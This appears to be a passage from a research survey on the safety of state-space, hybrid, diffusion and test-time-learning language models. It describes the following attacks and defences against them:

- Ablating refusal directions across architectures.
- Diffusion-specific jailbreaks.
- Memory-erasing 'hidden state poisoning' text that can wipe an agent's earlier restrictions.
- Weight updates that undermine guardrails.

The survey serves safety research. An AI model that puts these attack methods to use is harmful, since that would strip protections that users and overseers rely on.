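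Paulo and colleagues didn't trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together. Later studies have begun to examine how these models work internally. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few features from a large learned set, and found that the information for a task was concentrated in a small share of those features. *SpectralGuard* (2026) still calls the interpretability of state-space models "nascent".

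### Tracing the work inside hybrids

Researchers can still inspect attention patterns in hybrid models, but the patterns can be misleading. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) found that retrieval stayed nearly perfect with as few as 15% of the attention heads, and concluded that the recurrent layers don't contribute to retrieval.

Later experiments contradict that conclusion. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. It then replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. In 97–99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. The recurrent layers evidently build the query that attention then uses to look up the answer.

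When Zeng and colleagues removed the same block instead, the model still gave the right answers. The next attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers compensated. A researcher who only removed parts could wrongly conclude that this block did nothing. In larger Qwen3.5 models, several blocks share the job, which makes it harder to trace.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions that require two linked facts. Attention did most of the retrieval, but in some hybrids the recurrent layers after the last attention layer also retrieved facts from their own memory. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids did this, so researchers have to check each model.

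The two kinds of memory also seem to affect behaviour differently. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested two small hybrids by letting them read a text and then erasing either the KV cache or the recurrent memory. With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at exact lookup but almost never followed an instruction to answer in a certain language. With only the recurrent memory, lookup accuracy fell to zero, but the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on the language instruction. A model with only the cache could correctly say that it had been told to answer in French and still reply to other questions in English.

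Erasing one memory puts a model in an unnatural state, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one prompt with the recurrent memory from another. At least 99% of answers took their fact from the first prompt and their language from the second. The study covered only language and persona, not safety instructions. If safety instructions work the same way, inspecting attention could show that a model can retrieve a rule but not whether it will follow it.

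### Looped and diffusion models

There is less research on looped models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results of arithmetic problems in Huginn's internal vectors and found limited evidence of readable steps. How readable the vectors were depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

In a diffusion language model, the same layer processes both blanks and finished words, so *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains separate sparse autoencoders for the two kinds of position. Sparse autoencoders carry over, but researchers have to adapt them to how these models generate text.

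### Do refusals work the same way?

In a transformer, refusal depends largely on a single direction among its internal vectors. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether other architectures share this direction. They calculated a rotation that lines up Llama 3.1's internal vectors with those of another model, applied it to Llama's refusal direction, and removed the resulting direction from the other model. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

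| Model and layer type | Unchanged | Llama's refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result is clear for Falcon-Mamba and for Zamba2's Mamba layers. It is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing a random direction also did a lot of damage, and it is inconclusive for Zamba2's attention layers.

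A safety team could reuse much of its work, but would have to measure the refusal direction again in each architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan had to measure it in what each layer adds to the residual stream, because using a direction measured in the running total broke the model's output. A detector carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba, while one trained from scratch on the same few labelled examples caught 62.8%. Both raised false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts.

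They also built a defence that strengthens the refusal direction whenever a detector flags a prompt. The defence reduced the success rate of one kind of jailbreak (an attempt to get past a model's refusals) in every type of model.

| Model | Type | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
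| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 (defence in the attention layers) | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0% |

The defence did no better than sending a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired. The success rates without the defence are also a poor guide to which architecture is safest. The two transformers' rates are 73 points apart, and the other models' rates all fall between them, so differences in training could easily explain the results.

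In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), the hybrid Qwen3-Next was among the three safest of 32 models, but the models also differed in size and training, so its ranking may not be due to its architecture. There seems to be no published comparison of refusals between a transformer and a recurrent or hybrid model with the same size, pretraining and safety training.

### Text that erases a recurrent memory

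Hostile text can make a recurrent layer lose information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies its memory by a new factor at every token, and such text can lower these factors. Six factors of 0.3 in a row would leave less than 0.1% of the earlier memory. A transformer doesn't have this weakness because it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, whatever comes later.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this on Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The models read summaries of scientific papers, sometimes followed by hostile text, and then answered questions about them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's average score fell 62%, from 0.24 without hostile text to 0.09 with it.

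Pythia's score didn't drop, but it started at only 0.03, so it could hardly have fallen further. SmolLM3, a stronger transformer of similar size, stayed above 0.98, but it was trained differently. The experiment therefore shows that Mamba is vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence that an equally capable transformer would be safe.

Attention layers only partly protect hybrid models from text that erases their memory. The hybrid Jamba withstood plain-language attacks, but its performance collapsed under attacks that Le Mercier and colleagues had optimised using a model's internals. Memory-erasing text also made Jamba more likely to follow other instructions hidden in a document. Such text could in principle erase a restriction that a user gave an agent hours earlier.

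Adding a reminder to focus on the earlier summaries raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.09 to 0.17. A better defence is to catch the hostile text before it reaches the main model. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual activity in a separate Mamba model. In tests on CVs, its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3%. On hostile text structured differently from its training examples, it scored 91.6%. The detector processes about 1,000 tokens per second, so a million-token document would take around 16 minutes.

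*SpectralGuard* monitors a single number that indicates how much of the layer's compact memory each update preserves. If that number falls sharply, the layer is losing what it had stored. An ordinary transformer has no equivalent number because later tokens don't erase its cache.

### Diffusion models have different weak points

*The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found that diffusion models resist existing jailbreaks about as well as left-to-right models do, but are highly vulnerable to an attack designed for diffusion models. A diffusion model could therefore score well on a test suite built for left-to-right models and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

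A left-to-right model usually refuses in its first few words, while a diffusion model may fill in other parts of its answer first. *A2D* (2025) therefore trains a diffusion model to refuse at any step and in any order of generation. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) also proposes a defence specific to diffusion models and reports that it works without making them less useful.

### Safety training after conversion

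Converting a transformer into a hybrid could weaken its refusals even if its general abilities survive. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), which introduced the HALO conversion method, warns that behaviour learned in safety training "may be diminished". It says all existing conversion methods share this shortcoming but doesn't measure the effect. HALO trains the new model on educational web pages, which contain few harmful requests, so the model gets little training in reproducing the original's refusals.

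Studies of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, provide indirect evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that simple distillation to improve reasoning made models less safe. In *Imprinting* (2026), models that learned from a harm-avoiding teacher behaved more safely than those that learned from a harm-accepting one, so these tendencies can carry over. Neither study tested conversion to a hybrid.

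No published test seems to compare a model's refusals before and after such a conversion. One would be fairly easy to run, since the original transformer provides a nearly ideal comparison. Until someone does, it is sensible to give the converted model the same safety evaluation as any other, as *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), another paper on conversion, recommends.

### Models that change after the test

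Evaluators test a model with the weights it has at release. If the model then learns from what it reads, its users get answers from different weights. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured the effect on safety by letting ordinary transformers update their weights on each harmful request before answering it. On average, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely changed. When an attacker could also supply training examples, the average reached 95%, and the large models were vulnerable too.

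These models went back to their original weights after every answer. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied updates that last for a whole conversation. They sent the same hostile messages to models with and without updates. The table shows the share of 100 harmful goals for which at least one of ten final answers was harmful.

| Model | Weights frozen | Weights updated |
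|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% |

This comparison isolates the effect of updates well because each model is its own control. Most of the increase disappeared when the updates used unrelated text or harmless text on the same topic, so the increase depended mainly on the content of the update text. The frozen models show that a conversation can also weaken refusals without any change in weights.

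Both studies added learning to ordinary transformers with at most 120 billion parameters. Neither tested designs with built-in learning, such as Titans or TTT-E2E, so the claim that those designs would have the same weakness is only a prediction.

Resetting the weights after each conversation protects the next user, but Feng and colleagues got harmful answers within a single conversation. An existing safety filter worked better, flagging every hostile conversation before the final request. Antonelli and colleagues had earlier proposed checking whether an update makes a private set of harmful texts more probable. That check caught their own basic attacks but missed every successful attack when Feng and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B.

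A service could also test copies of the updated weights with a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, and restore an earlier version if refusals drop. With TTT-E2E, running 200 test prompts after each of the roughly 100 updates in a 100,000-token conversation would mean generating 20,000 answers, so a service would have to check only a sample. Models such as Hope, which are meant to keep what they learn, would need regular retesting, because a full reset would also delete useful knowledge.

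### Longer inputs leave more to test

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* predicts that processing long inputs more efficiently will help agents work on longer tasks. If so, rare failures will matter more. If an agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each action, it would make at least one in about 1% of tasks with 100 actions and 63% of tasks with 10,000. Tests on short tasks would therefore seldom reveal the problem.

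Longer inputs also have more places for hostile text. Testing one sentence at every thousandth position in an 8,000-token input takes 8 runs, which means reading 64,000 tokens. A million-token input takes 1,000 runs and a billion tokens. If two sentences are harmful only in combination, the number of pairs of positions rises from 28 to nearly 500,000. Testers can't cover all of these, so they would have to search for the most dangerous cases or rely more on monitoring during use.

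This problem doesn't depend on replacing attention, since models with sparse attention already accept a million tokens.
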